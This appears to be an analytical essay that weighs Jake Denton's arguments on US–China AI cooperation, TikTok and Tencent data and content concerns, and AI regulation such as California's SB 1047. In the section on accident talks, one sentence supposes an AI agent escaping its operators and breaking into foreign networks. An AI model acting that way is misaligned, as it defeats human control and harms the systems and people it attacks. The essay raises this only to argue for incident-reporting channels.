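# Jake Denton on China, artificial intelligence and Chinese technology

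## Who Jake Denton is and why he opposes working with China on AI

Jake Denton is an American technology policy analyst. He was a research associate in the Tech Policy Center of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, until he became chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in February 2025. The FTC enforces American consumer protection and competition law, and its chief technology officer advises it on new technology. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* reports that Denton graduated from American University in 2021. The financial disclosure behind ProPublica's *Jake J. Denton* lists Heritage as his only source of pay above $5,000, so he seems to have written about China as a think-tank employee rather than on behalf of a company.

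Denton has written little, and nearly all of it is short opinion journalism. The dated pieces below come from The Heritage Foundation's *Jake Denton* page. The piece on video games comes from The Daily Signal's *Jake Denton* page, which gives no dates but lists it below an article from September 2022.

| Date | Piece | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Probably 2022 | *China Is Infiltrating Kids' Video Games With Propaganda and Spyware* | Chinese influence through games |
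| 3 November 2022 | *Government Officials Need To Ban TikTok From Operating in the U.S.* | TikTok |
| 8 December 2022 | *Apple May Soon Have To Choose Between China's WeChat, and Elon Musk's Twitter* | Apple's dependence on China |
| 11 October 2023 | *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI* (with Kara Frederick) | Cooperation with China on AI |
| 11 March 2024 | *Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab* | AI regulation and the large firms |
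| 19 April 2024 | *Tik, Tok: Time Is Running Out for Senate To Pass ByteDance Bill* | The forced sale of TikTok |

Denton no longer runs technology at the FTC. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), dated 5 December, lists Ian Mason as acting head of the Office of Technology, and an FTC web page gives his title as acting chief technology officer. Denton therefore left the post within ten months, though when and why is unclear. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), a report on the new hires, quoted an unnamed commission source warning Big Tech and any other company that breaks the law. Denton has made no known argument about China since he joined the FTC, so his case has to be judged by what he wrote at Heritage.

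### The October 2023 article

Only one of those pieces deals directly with cooperation on AI, and Denton wrote it with Kara Frederick, then the director of his center. In *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, Frederick and Denton (2023) responded to a September 2023 speech to the United Nations in which President Biden promised to work with other leaders, including competitors, to harness AI for good. They objected that working with China "would only empower" the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to write the rules for the technology. They left out the second half of Biden's sentence, which was about protecting citizens from AI's gravest risks, even though the better arguments for talking to Beijing are about risk.

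Frederick and Denton's case against cooperation starts from how China uses AI at home. They describe a state data system in the western region of Xinjiang that flags whole categories of people for detention, a project with the company iFlytek to pick out individual voices in phone calls, and "Sharp Eyes", a surveillance programme that combines video with other personal records.

This part is well supported. The Xinjiang system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app that feeds it and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Later that year the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists released leaked Chinese documents, the *China Cables*, which include a bulletin covering one week of June 2017. That week the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang, and officials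 sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training. The iFlytek claim also comes from Human Rights Watch, which described the voice project in 2017 as a pilot. Frederick and Denton wrote about it in the present tense six years later without saying how far it had progressed.

They then argue that China sells these tools abroad. In Ecuador, they write, Huawei helped build a network of more than 4,000 cameras for the police and intelligence services. CloudWalk has biometric data partnerships in Zimbabwe, Malaysian police wear cameras from the startup Yitu, and Pakistan has bought predictive policing and "smart city" systems. Overall, they cite 296 surveillance relationships in 96 countries.

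That number is hard to use because a "relationship" could be a national camera network or a single contract with one city. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, counted countries instead and found Chinese firms supplying AI surveillance technology in 63 of them. So the claim of a large export trade is right, whatever the exact figure. But Feldstein also found that American firms supplied AI surveillance technology in 32 countries, and that about half of the world's advanced democracies used such technology. Frederick and Denton say the CCP exports to "like-minded governments", which fits Zimbabwe better than Ecuador, where voters choose the government. Much of the trade looks like ordinary sales to any police force that can pay.

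### The military claims

The third premise is the most important because it links cooperation to harm for the United States. It rests on military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian technology and companies to serve its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). If that policy works as intended, a foreign laboratory that helps a Chinese university or company also helps the PLA, intentionally or not.

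Frederick and Denton rely mainly on General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who argued in 2019 that the work of companies like Google in China gave the Chinese military "a direct benefit". The quotation is fair. Dunford first told a Senate committee that the benefit was indirect, then corrected himself and said it was really more of a direct one. Google answered that it was not working with the Chinese military. Dunford was judging a company's business in China, not talks between governments.

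The article's versions of two other military claims differ from their source, the Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power. Frederick and Denton write that the 2020 report revealed that the CCP "has already developed armed swarming drones" that use AI to find and attack targets. The passage in the report concerns a private company, Ziyan, which had exhibited such drones and claimed they could do this. The article treats the company's sales pitch as proof of a finished weapon and attributes that weapon to the Party. Military-civil fusion can't justify that attribution by making the difference between Ziyan and the state thin, because the example was supposed to help prove that the difference is thin.

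They also write that the PLA intended to use AI to find and strike weak points in "U.S. operating systems". But the 2022 report uses the term "operational system", meaning the whole arrangement of sensors, networks and forces with which the United States fights. A reader of the article would think of hacking software such as Windows, while the report describes something more alarming that involves missiles as much as software.

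As evidence of China's intent, Frederick and Denton say that its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 "explicitly seeks first mover advantage at the expense of other nations". The plan sets that goal for 2030 and speaks of building a first-mover advantage, but "at the expense of other nations" is their interpretation. The plan also calls for deeper international cooperation on AI law and shared safety problems, though one can doubt that Beijing meant it. They also quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, and add that the CCP "got the message". But China published its plan in July of that year, before Putin made the remark in September.

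The premise holds despite these errors. Clearly, China is building military AI and wants civilian firms to help. But most of the errors make China look like a single actor with a single plan, and the conclusion depends on that picture more than the premise does.

### What they would do instead

Frederick and Denton offer three remedies. The United States should assert itself more in the international bodies that set technical standards, the specifications that companies around the world follow when they build products. American companies should open parts of their AI systems to outside inspection, so that others can find and fix malicious uses. Congress should promote explainable AI, methods for showing how a system arrived at its output, so that people affected by a system can audit it.

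The advice on standards is sensible, and following it means engaging with China. Chinese companies and officials sit on the standards bodies, and nobody can win an argument there without negotiating with them. So Frederick and Denton do not really oppose all dealings with Beijing over the rules for AI, but want the United States to have a stronger presence in those bodies.

Opening models is harder to reconcile with their argument. Their example is GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI released a smaller version in 2019 but held back the full model for fear of misuse, releasing it in stages over the year. If the worry about cooperation is that American know-how will reach the PLA, publishing that know-how would get it there faster than any joint committee. They could answer that they want to publish only a limited amount, and that American models will set the standard before China's do if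 the world adopts them early. That may be right, but it means accepting some leaks in return for an advantage, and cooperation should then be judged in the same way.

Explainability is the weakest of the three as an answer to China. Frederick and Denton warn that without it the world could see more "black box systems" like the Chinese algorithms that covertly sort people by ethnicity. But the problem with those algorithms is that people built them to sort by ethnicity, and an explainable version would still do that.

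### Does the conclusion follow?

Frederick and Denton argue that countries can work together on AI only when they agree about what it is for, and that Washington and Beijing are hopelessly far apart on that question. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first is doubtful because "cooperation on AI" covers several activities that need quite different amounts of agreement.

The article is strongest on joint research. Two laboratories that write a paper together share methods, and military-civil fusion gives the PLA a way to obtain them. Better evidence than the article offers comes from the Financial Times, which reported in 2019 that Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing had written AI papers with academics from a university run by the Chinese military. Sharing results can do this kind of harm whether or not the collaborators share values. Some joint research is surely harmless,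 and American laboratories would lose some talent under a blanket ban. Still, Frederick and Denton are right to ask anyone who wants to collaborate with Chinese institutions on advanced AI to explain why the PLA would not benefit.

The danger with shared standards is that China would shape the rules to suit itself, and the evidence on surveillance exports is relevant here. A country that sells cameras to dozens of governments would like the world's technical standards to suit its cameras. But staying away from the negotiations would let Beijing write the standards, so the article recommends taking part.

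Talks on preventing accidents are different, and the evidence hardly applies to them. Suppose that a military AI system misreads a radar track near Taiwan, or that an AI agent escapes its operators and starts breaking into foreign networks. Each government would want to tell the other quickly that it had not ordered an attack, and to be believed. For that, both sides need only want to avoid an accidental war, even if they disagree about how to use AI. The United States set up its hotline with Moscow in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 the two navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from colliding. The Soviet Union ran prison camps and armed American enemies throughout this period, but nobody saw the hotline as an endorsement of that, and it gave the Soviets no weapons.

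This seems to me the best argument for limited talks, and the Xinjiang material doesn't weaken it. If anything, the military premise strengthens it, because the more AI the PLA puts into its weapons, the more there is to discuss.

The objection to the talks is that Beijing would exploit them, and there is better evidence for this than the article gives. China has a poor record with such arrangements. In 2015 Xi Jinping promised President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking, and by late 2018 American officials were saying it had broken the promise. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military channels in retaliation. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused to take the American defence secretary's call. A hotline is of little use if one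 side answers only when relations are good. Beijing could also treat the talks as a favour and ask for something in return, such as looser controls on the sale of advanced chips.

A subtler worry is that the knowledge used to make AI systems safe often also helps make them reliable, and greater reliability would improve drones. If American experts explained how they test a model for dangerous failures, the PLA might learn something useful.

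The worry about safety methods is a good reason to keep technical exchange out of the talks, or to limit it to what is already public. The broken promises are a good reason not to rely on Chinese assurances when deciding what to build or deploy. But neither is much of a reason to refuse a channel for reporting incidents, which requires little of Washington and gives away little even if Beijing ignores it. A case against that channel would have to show that the talks make Washington complacent or that it makes real concessions to get them. Both are possible, but Frederick and Denton do not argue for either.

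### The talks of 2026

A president of Denton's own party has since agreed to a dialogue with China on AI, which tests Denton's position. In July 2026, Baeza Garcia's *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September* (2026) reported that the two governments were preparing to discuss the risks of their most powerful models. They reached an agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington that September. According to the White House, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua,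 confirmed the dialogue and the channel but still called the subject artificial intelligence.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. A sceptic like Denton would notice that phrase, because advancing AI is not the same as preventing accidents with it, and a dialogue on "benefits" as well as risks leaves room for Beijing to ask for more than crisis communications.

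Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the major achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work, and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

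The public terms of the two agreements neither send American technology to China nor give the CCP authority over anyone else's rules, the two harms that Frederick and Denton predicted. The restrictions on Chinese companies suggest that an administration can talk with China about accidents and compete hard with it in the same month, although the article treats these as a choice between "collaborating with despots" and leadership.

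The agreements lack specifics. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The promise about human involvement is even weaker, because "involved" could mean an officer who studies each target or one who presses a button forty times a minute, and an outsider cannot tell which by looking at a drone. If the PLA broke the promise, Washington might well not find out. Denton has made no known comment on any of this, but his distrust of Beijing is most useful here, because it is a reason to ask how anyone would check that China was keeping its promises.

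## TikTok, Tencent and WeChat as channels for the Chinese state

Denton wrote more about Chinese apps and games than about talks with Beijing. He mainly criticizes ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and has stakes in game studios around the world. He says they give the CCP Americans' personal data, influence over what Americans watch and play, software with deep access to their computers, and a way to pressure Congress. Denton tends not to separate these claims, but each needs its own evidence, because a company could keep its users' data safe and still suppress videos about Tibet.

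### Access to data

The claim about data has the best support. In the Heritage Foundation's *Tik, Tok* (2024), which first appeared in Newsweek, Denton wrote that people in China had accessed American users' data and that ByteDance had spied on American journalists. He added that a former ByteDance executive claimed the CCP had a backdoor into the data.

Frederick (2023), in *TikTok Generation*, had given the details a year earlier, citing recordings of internal TikTok meetings that BuzzFeed obtained. The recordings show that engineers in China repeatedly accessed Americans' private data, including birthdays and phone numbers, over at least four months in 2021 and 2022. ByteDance also admitted that employees had used TikTok data to try to locate at least two American journalists, apparently to find out who was leaking to them. This was a serious abuse, but no public evidence shows that the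 Chinese state asked for it. The backdoor claim is weaker, because the executive, Yintao Yu, made it in a lawsuit over his dismissal and ByteDance denied it.

Chinese law links these companies to the state. Frederick quotes Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which every organization and citizen must "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". A company in Beijing could hardly refuse a request for such help or challenge it before an independent court, and outsiders would probably never hear about it. An analysis by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found this threat of legal control "real and ongoing".

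The law covers any data that ByteDance's staff in China can access, so access matters more than where the servers are. In a December 2022 interview with Aschieris (2022), published as *Here's Why TikTok's Days in America May Be Winding Down*, Denton wrongly said that children's data was "just stored in Beijing". TikTok stored American data in the United States and Singapore, but the problem was that people in Beijing could access it.

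In the Heritage Foundation's *China Is Infiltrating Kids' Video Games With Propaganda and Spyware* (August 2022), Denton wrote that a database used by Chinese police held over 300 million messages from Tencent's platforms and games. On *How China Is Taking Control of Video Gaming*, a Heritage Foundation podcast about the article, he said that the police had access to "every single message" on a Tencent platform. The database can't support that claim. Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found it open on the internet in 2019. Its messages came from Chinese chat services, many of them apparently from internet cafes in China. The database is good evidence of how China watches its own people, but it isn't evidence about American teenagers.

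Denton says little about WeChat itself, although better evidence was available. In 2020 the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto showed that WeChat analysed files sent between accounts registered outside China and used the results to censor users inside the country.

### Influence over content

Denton's main example from games is Ubisoft, the French studio behind the historical series Assassin's Creed. Tencent bought 5% of Ubisoft in 2018 and then, he writes, began to exert its influence. He says that in 2021 Ubisoft removed skulls and gambling imagery from some games to sell them in China, and reversed the changes when Western players objected.

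The episode is real, though it happened in November 2018, and nothing in it shows that Tencent asked for the changes. On the podcast, Denton gave a commercial explanation. He said that players everywhere compete on the same maps, and China has content rules while America mostly doesn't, so everyone gets the Chinese version. This does give China influence, but it would have the same influence if Tencent owned no shares. The stronger claim in the transcript, that China wants influence rather than profit, comes from Mike Gonzalez, another Heritage fellow.

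Denton also feared that a larger stake would let Tencent change the history in Assassin's Creed, though he gives no example of a changed scene. Tencent has since bought about a quarter of the Ubisoft subsidiary that makes the series, in a €1.16 billion deal agreed in 2025, so the worry is more pressing now than when he raised it. A better example than the skulls comes from Tencent's competitor NetEase. In January 2025, players of its game Marvel Rivals found that they could not type "Tiananmen Square" in the chat.

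Denton cites American intelligence agencies, which said in 2024 that TikTok accounts run by a Chinese propaganda arm had "reportedly" targeted candidates of both parties in the 2022 midterm elections. He left out the word "reportedly". More importantly, running accounts on TikTok is different from controlling it, and Chinese propagandists have run accounts on Facebook and X too. To show that Beijing controls TikTok, Denton needs evidence that ByteDance changed what its algorithm recommended to Americans because Beijing wanted it to.

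The American government had published no such evidence when Congress acted, as opponents noted in WHYY's *Senate passes bill forcing TikTok's parent company to sell or face ban* (2024). Stanley (2025), in a policy note for the Quincy Institute, similarly complains that the House committee report behind the law described what China could do rather than what it had done. The best public evidence is probably a set of searches by the Network Contagion Research Institute, in which terms such as "Tiananmen" and "Uyghur" brought up a smaller share of videos critical of China on TikTok than on Instagram or YouTube. TikTok disputed the method.

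John McEntee, a senior fellow at Heritage's own Project 2025, offered a possible innocent explanation in Jewish Insider's *Heritage senior fellow claims there's 'no evidence' of Chinese censorship on TikTok*, arguing that most Americans don't think much about the Uyghurs. McEntee promotes his dating app on TikTok, so he had a stake in the question. His point could explain why few people post such videos, but it doesn't as easily explain why people who search for them find fewer critical ones on TikTok than on Instagram.

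Denton's other argument compares TikTok with Douyin, ByteDance's app for China. In Audacy's *Is TikTok a Chinese data collection platform?* he said the Chinese version promotes self-help while the American one corrupts children. He gave Aschieris a simpler reason for the difference when he said that ByteDance made a separate app because Beijing would have outlawed one like TikTok. Strict censorship in China and light regulation in America are enough to explain the difference.

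### Vanguard

Vanguard is the anti-cheat program for Valorant, an online shooting game from Riot Games, a Los Angeles studio that Tencent owns outright. Some players cheat with programs that aim for them or read the game's memory to show opponents through walls. These programs can hide in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. An ordinary anti-cheat program relies on the kernel for information about what is running, and a cheat in the kernel can falsify that information. Riot therefore put part of Vanguard in the kernel too. That part starts with the computer so that it loads before a cheat can.

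Denton correctly objected in print that Vanguard ran even when nobody had opened the game, and that this broke with the industry standard. On the podcast, though, he mistakenly said that "kernel level" means a program is always on. The term describes where a program runs. Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye, two widely used alternatives, also run in the kernel but normally start with the game.

Software in this position could read files, record keystrokes and hide its own activity, and a single update could make a harmless version dangerous. But Denton states as fact that Tencent "has used its games to spy on Americans" without showing that it did. His evidence is that players accused Vanguard of logging which programs they used, but any anti-cheat program has to look at what else is running to find cheats. He acknowledges that Riot denied the allegations and changed the software.

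Proof of spying could be network traffic that carried personal files to Tencent, or code in Vanguard that had no use except surveillance. Security researchers can look for both, but none has published either. Beijing would also have a less direct way to get data than at ByteDance, because Tencent would have to persuade Riot's American engineers to build the spying tool or hide it from them. A parent might still reasonably decide not to trust Vanguard that much for the sake of a game.

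### Pressure on Congress

TikTok campaigned openly against the bill to force its sale. In March 2024 the app urged users to call their representatives, and they flooded congressional offices with calls. Denton says that some made threats of violence. He also cites a $2.1 million advertising campaign aimed at vulnerable Senate Democrats, and accuses TikTok of "weaponizing its user base".

American companies also rally their users against legislation, as Google did in 2012 when it used its home page to recruit opponents of a copyright bill. Denton seems to dislike the practice whoever is behind it. An automatic transcript of his interview on The Federalist's podcast does not label the speakers, but the person answering the questions condemns American firms for spending money to defeat antitrust bills, calls those firms only marginally better than foreign ones, and calls for a ban on all of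 ByteDance's American operations. TikTok differs from the American companies because the Chinese government might direct it to mobilize its users. If that government could rally millions of American voters during a crisis over Taiwan, it would have a power that it could not get by spending money on lobbying.

In April 2024 the House passed the TikTok divest-or-ban bill by 360 votes to 58 as part of a foreign aid package, despite a "massive lobbying effort" against it (Dennis and Barinka, 2024, *Congress puts TikTok divest-or-ban bill on fast track*).

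Denton blamed the delay in the Senate on Maria Cantwell alone. Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, wanted hearings and doubted that the bill would survive in court. Denton called this a "pretext" and suggested that she really wanted a win for her own bill. Heritage dates his article 19 April. Two days earlier, Cantwell had announced her support for a revised version that met her request for more time. It gave ByteDance nine months to sell instead of six, plus three more if a sale was under way. The House passed it on 20 April. Cantwell spoke for it in the Senate, which approved it on 23 April by 79 votes to 18.

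So the charge was unfair, or at least out of date within days. Denton also warned that amendments could unravel the bill, but this amendment helped it pass. She was right about the timetable, because the sale took 21 months.

### Apple's dependence on China

Denton gives his fullest account of Chinese influence over an American company in the Heritage Foundation's *Apple May Soon Have To Choose* (2022). He writes that China made nearly 95% of iPhones and accounted for more than a fifth of Apple's revenue, and that Apple reportedly agreed in 2016 to a deal worth almost $275 billion to develop the Chinese economy. The revenue figure is slightly high, and Apple has since moved much of its production for American customers to India, but Apple clearly depended on China in 2022.

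His examples of obedience vary in accuracy. Apple did remove a map app that Hong Kong protesters used in 2019 to see where the police were. But it did not disable AirDrop, its file-sharing feature, during the protests against China's COVID lockdowns. Some weeks before those protests began, it had limited Chinese users to receiving files from strangers for ten minutes at a time. The limit hurt protesters and suited Beijing, and Apple never gave a convincing reason for introducing it there first.

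Denton contrasts this with Apple's refusal to drop TikTok when Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked it to. Carr's letter had no legal force, and Apple did remove TikTok from its store in January 2025, when an American law required it to. Apple seems to obey whichever government can punish it, which is a problem in China because of what the government there asks for. Denton mentions WeChat only at the end, where he speculates that Apple might side with China if Elon Musk built a competing app.

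### The law in court

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Denton wanted, bars app stores and hosting firms from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gives up control of the app.

McEntee and others called this censorship. The Heritage Foundation's *Conservatives Have Been Warning About TikTok for Years* responds by quoting Frederick's statement that the First Amendment "does not apply to the Chinese Communist Party". But the 170 million Americans who used the app have First Amendment rights, and some of them sued.

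On 17 January 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It accepted keeping sensitive data on American users from China as such an interest, but did not rule on whether the danger of manipulated content would have been enough by itself. The ruling therefore supports Denton on data but does not settle his claim about content.

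According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Court also refused to consider classified evidence, and the public has seen no compelling evidence that the threat is more than theoretical. Acting early still makes sense for data, because nobody can take back a copy once China has it. The case for acting early on content is weaker, because outsiders can look for the traces that a manipulated feed leaves. They would find them more easily if platforms had to disclose how their algorithms work, which American law does not require, according to DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024).

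Another objection is that China can get similar data from brokers, who sell Americans' personal information openly. Congress partly answered this in the same package by banning brokers from selling sensitive data to China. Heritage could rightly add that broker data, unlike TikTok, gives China no say over what people watch, but that reply relies on the content argument, which has less evidence behind it.

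### The joint venture of 2026

In December 2022 Denton predicted that Democrats would be reluctant to ban TikTok because they used it to campaign. The incentive he identified was real, but it affected a Republican instead. President Biden signed the law, and Donald Trump, who had gained a large following on the app in 2024 and said he had a warm spot for it, repeatedly postponed enforcement. The last pause ran until 23 January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*.

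ByteDance closed a deal the day before. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi together own 45% of the new American venture. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, describes how the two sides divided the work:

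| Function | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| American user data | The venture, on Oracle's servers |
| Content moderation | The venture |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it; the venture licenses and retrains it |
| Advertising and online sales | TikTok's global business |

Gordon points out that this largely follows Project Texas, TikTok's earlier plan to keep American data with Oracle and let outsiders inspect its code. In 2022, Denton called that plan "fake" and "theatrical" and said the data would always end up in Beijing, through a backdoor or spies. The new owners are a real difference, but if spies are enough to get the data, a complete sale would also fail his test, since China can plant a spy in an American company.

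By a less strict standard, the deal's main benefit is data protection. An American-controlled company now decides who can see users' data, and ByteDance's staff should no longer be able to open it at will. The gap is in advertising and shopping, which rely on information about users. Outsiders don't know how much of that information still reaches ByteDance. Denton used to ask why an app too dangerous for officials' phones was safe for children to use. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt reported in July 2026 that government lawyers consider the new TikTok exempt from the ban on government devices.

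The deal does less about content. Retraining the algorithm on American data changes what it has learned about viewers, but the code still comes from ByteDance, so a hidden bias in it could survive unless Oracle finds it. A licence is hard to reconcile with the law's ban on continuing cooperation over the algorithm, though the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies. After Denton left, the Heritage Foundation had set a higher standard in *Heritage Reaffirms Support for Effort to Force Chinese Divestment from TikTok* (2025), which demanded a "full, verifiable, enforceable divestment".

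Verification has hardly begun. In July, Rozen (2026) wrote in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* that ByteDance had disclosed few details and that the venture's security chief would appear before the House China committee in September. TikTok pulled out, and according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026), it is now due at a public round table on 15 December, where members plan to ask about Chinese influence over the algorithm.

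TikTok can still mobilise its American users, but the new investors have far more say than Beijing over how it does so. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, still has one of the venture's seven board seats. Within days of the deal, users accused the app of suppressing videos critical of Trump. The venture blamed a power cut at a data centre, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed cases of suppression and ordered an investigation. Denton sometimes worried about any owner having this power, and the deal does little to address that concern.

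The deal does not cover software with deep access to computers. Tencent still owns Riot, which extended Vanguard to League of Legends, its most popular game, in 2024. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Tencent rejects that label, and the listing does not require it to sell anything.

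## Why he says AI regulation would cost America its lead

Denton distrusts large American technology companies as well as ByteDance and Tencent, and he criticized the American ones in three articles in 2024. *Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab* appeared in the magazine Compact in March. The Heritage Foundation published *The U.S. Shouldn't Go the Way of Europe on AI* in May and *California's Gift to Big Tech* in June, both of which warn against new AI regulation.

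None of the three contains the whole argument, but together they give its four steps. Large companies can easily afford to comply with AI rules, but small ones can't. Large companies know this, so they lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, which is called regulatory capture. These rules do the most harm to open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, because small teams depend on them. Progress then slows, and America loses ground to countries that treat developers better.

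Denton's March article covers only the power of the large firms. In it he discussed Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding promise of openness. He argued that a business that adopts a closed model, which it can use only through the owner's service, lets Microsoft or Google shape its work from within. He wrote about compliance costs for small firms mainly in the June article.

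### Where China comes in

Denton doesn't discuss China in any of the three. The rivals in the May article are Canada, Saudi Arabia with a $40 billion investment fund, and the United Arab Emirates, which he says was tempting European researchers with golden visas and its Falcon model. It is hard to see how China would benefit if Europe lost a French startup to Toronto. Denton warns that the winner of the AI race will shape the century, and given his other work he probably had China in mind. But he never explains why fewer American startups would help China in particular.

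He came closer in an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation, quoted in Conservative Daily News' *Experts Warn US Could End Up On 'Losing End'*. Any Silicon Valley company with a presence in China, he said, is "going to in some way, be trying to please China". That would connect the two halves of his work, because if regulation leaves American AI to a few giants with business in China to protect, Beijing gains influence over American AI. This argument is more interesting than the one about a race. It fits Apple and perhaps Microsoft, but it fits OpenAI and Anthropic badly, since neither offers its models in China.

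### What he would regulate

Denton has supported some regulation. In September 2022 he praised a bill to raise fees on the largest mergers as a step toward holding Big Tech accountable, according to the Heritage Foundation's list of his articles. He told Fox News in July 2023 that Congress should pass AI legislation, according to a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald when he joined the FTC. In *Breaking Down The Big Tech Policy Battle*, an episode of the podcast The Federalist Radio Hour, he discussed why the country needs a regulatory framework to rein in Big Tech.

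Denton is also open to some rules in his 2024 articles. In May he called it reasonable to demand more transparency in some companies' models. In June he suggested that lawmakers regulate how people use a model instead of how powerful it is, and gave privacy violations as an example. He gives no details of either proposal, such as who would enforce it or what a small company with a closed model would have to publish.

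### The threshold in SB 1047

The June article attacks Senate Bill 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, test whether the model could cause "critical harm", and be able to shut it down. Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

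The bill classified models as large by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Denton gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*, but the final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations in total.

The difference is enormous. Suppose that one AI chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second in training. Then 25,000 chips do 10^19 per second and reach the threshold in

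10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

A large company could do that in 2024. To perform 10^26 operations every second, it would need 250 billion chips (10^26 ÷ (4×10^14)), or about thirty for every person alive.

The mistake was common. The law firm Covington also made it, in *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024). The bill did contain a per-second figure, 10^20, but only to define the computing clusters whose operators had to check on their customers. Denton's argument doesn't depend on the mistake, but the mistake hides from his readers that the threshold was a total amount of computation, which a company could reach by running its chips for longer.

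He also names GPT-4 as an example of a system at this level. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which analysed the bill six days after Heritage published his article, the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the threshold. So the bill would not have covered any model that existed then.

### Who would have had to comply

The bill also applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. The run described above takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $174 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, a plausible price for 2024. If the price fell below about $1.44, the same run would cost less than $100 million. Cheaper computing would therefore have exempted more developers over time, and only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million threshold.

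Denton knew about this test, which an amendment had just added, and called it insufficient. He wrote that the reporting rules would still burden "developers with meager resources" and make it nearly impossible for smaller companies to compete. Going by his own description of the bill, this claim is wrong, because a developer with meager resources doesn't spend $100 million on a single training run.

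Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, made a better attempt. Its letter to Wiener that August pointed out that many startups raise well over $100 million to train models (a16z, 2024). Such a company can pay for computing but may have few lawyers, and the bill's safety plans and audits would have taken up its time. This is a fair point about a handful of very well-funded companies.

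The letter is less convincing about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. At that stage the bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, and it set no minimum cost. But at the price used above, that much computing costs about $50 million, so the threshold already excluded small firms before the final text added a $10 million minimum. a16z also warned that three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, but it was counting their whole training runs, and the threshold applied only to extra training of a model that the bill already covered.

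The letter also wrongly claimed that a startup would have come under the bill just by adapting someone else's large model. The duties fell on the "developer", meaning whoever first trained the model or fine-tuned it beyond the threshold. Wiener correctly argued, in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), that the cost tests would exempt most smaller startups.

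The first step of Denton's argument has good general support that he doesn't use. After Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites dropped about 15% of their outside technology vendors and that the market became more concentrated, to Google's benefit. But the GDPR applies to companies of every size. A regulator worried about that result would want a high threshold for coverage, like the one in SB 1047.

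### Who wanted the rules

Denton had reason to suspect the large firms. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models, and OpenAI would have been among the first to get a licence. A year later Denton wrote that AI lobbying had grown by 185% in 2023, "largely driven" by a handful of tech giants that wanted licensing. The figure seems to come from a CNBC report, based on OpenSecrets data, that the number of organizations lobbying on AI had risen from 158 to more than 450. A handful of giants can't account for nearly 300 new organizations, many of which presumably lobbied against what the giants wanted.

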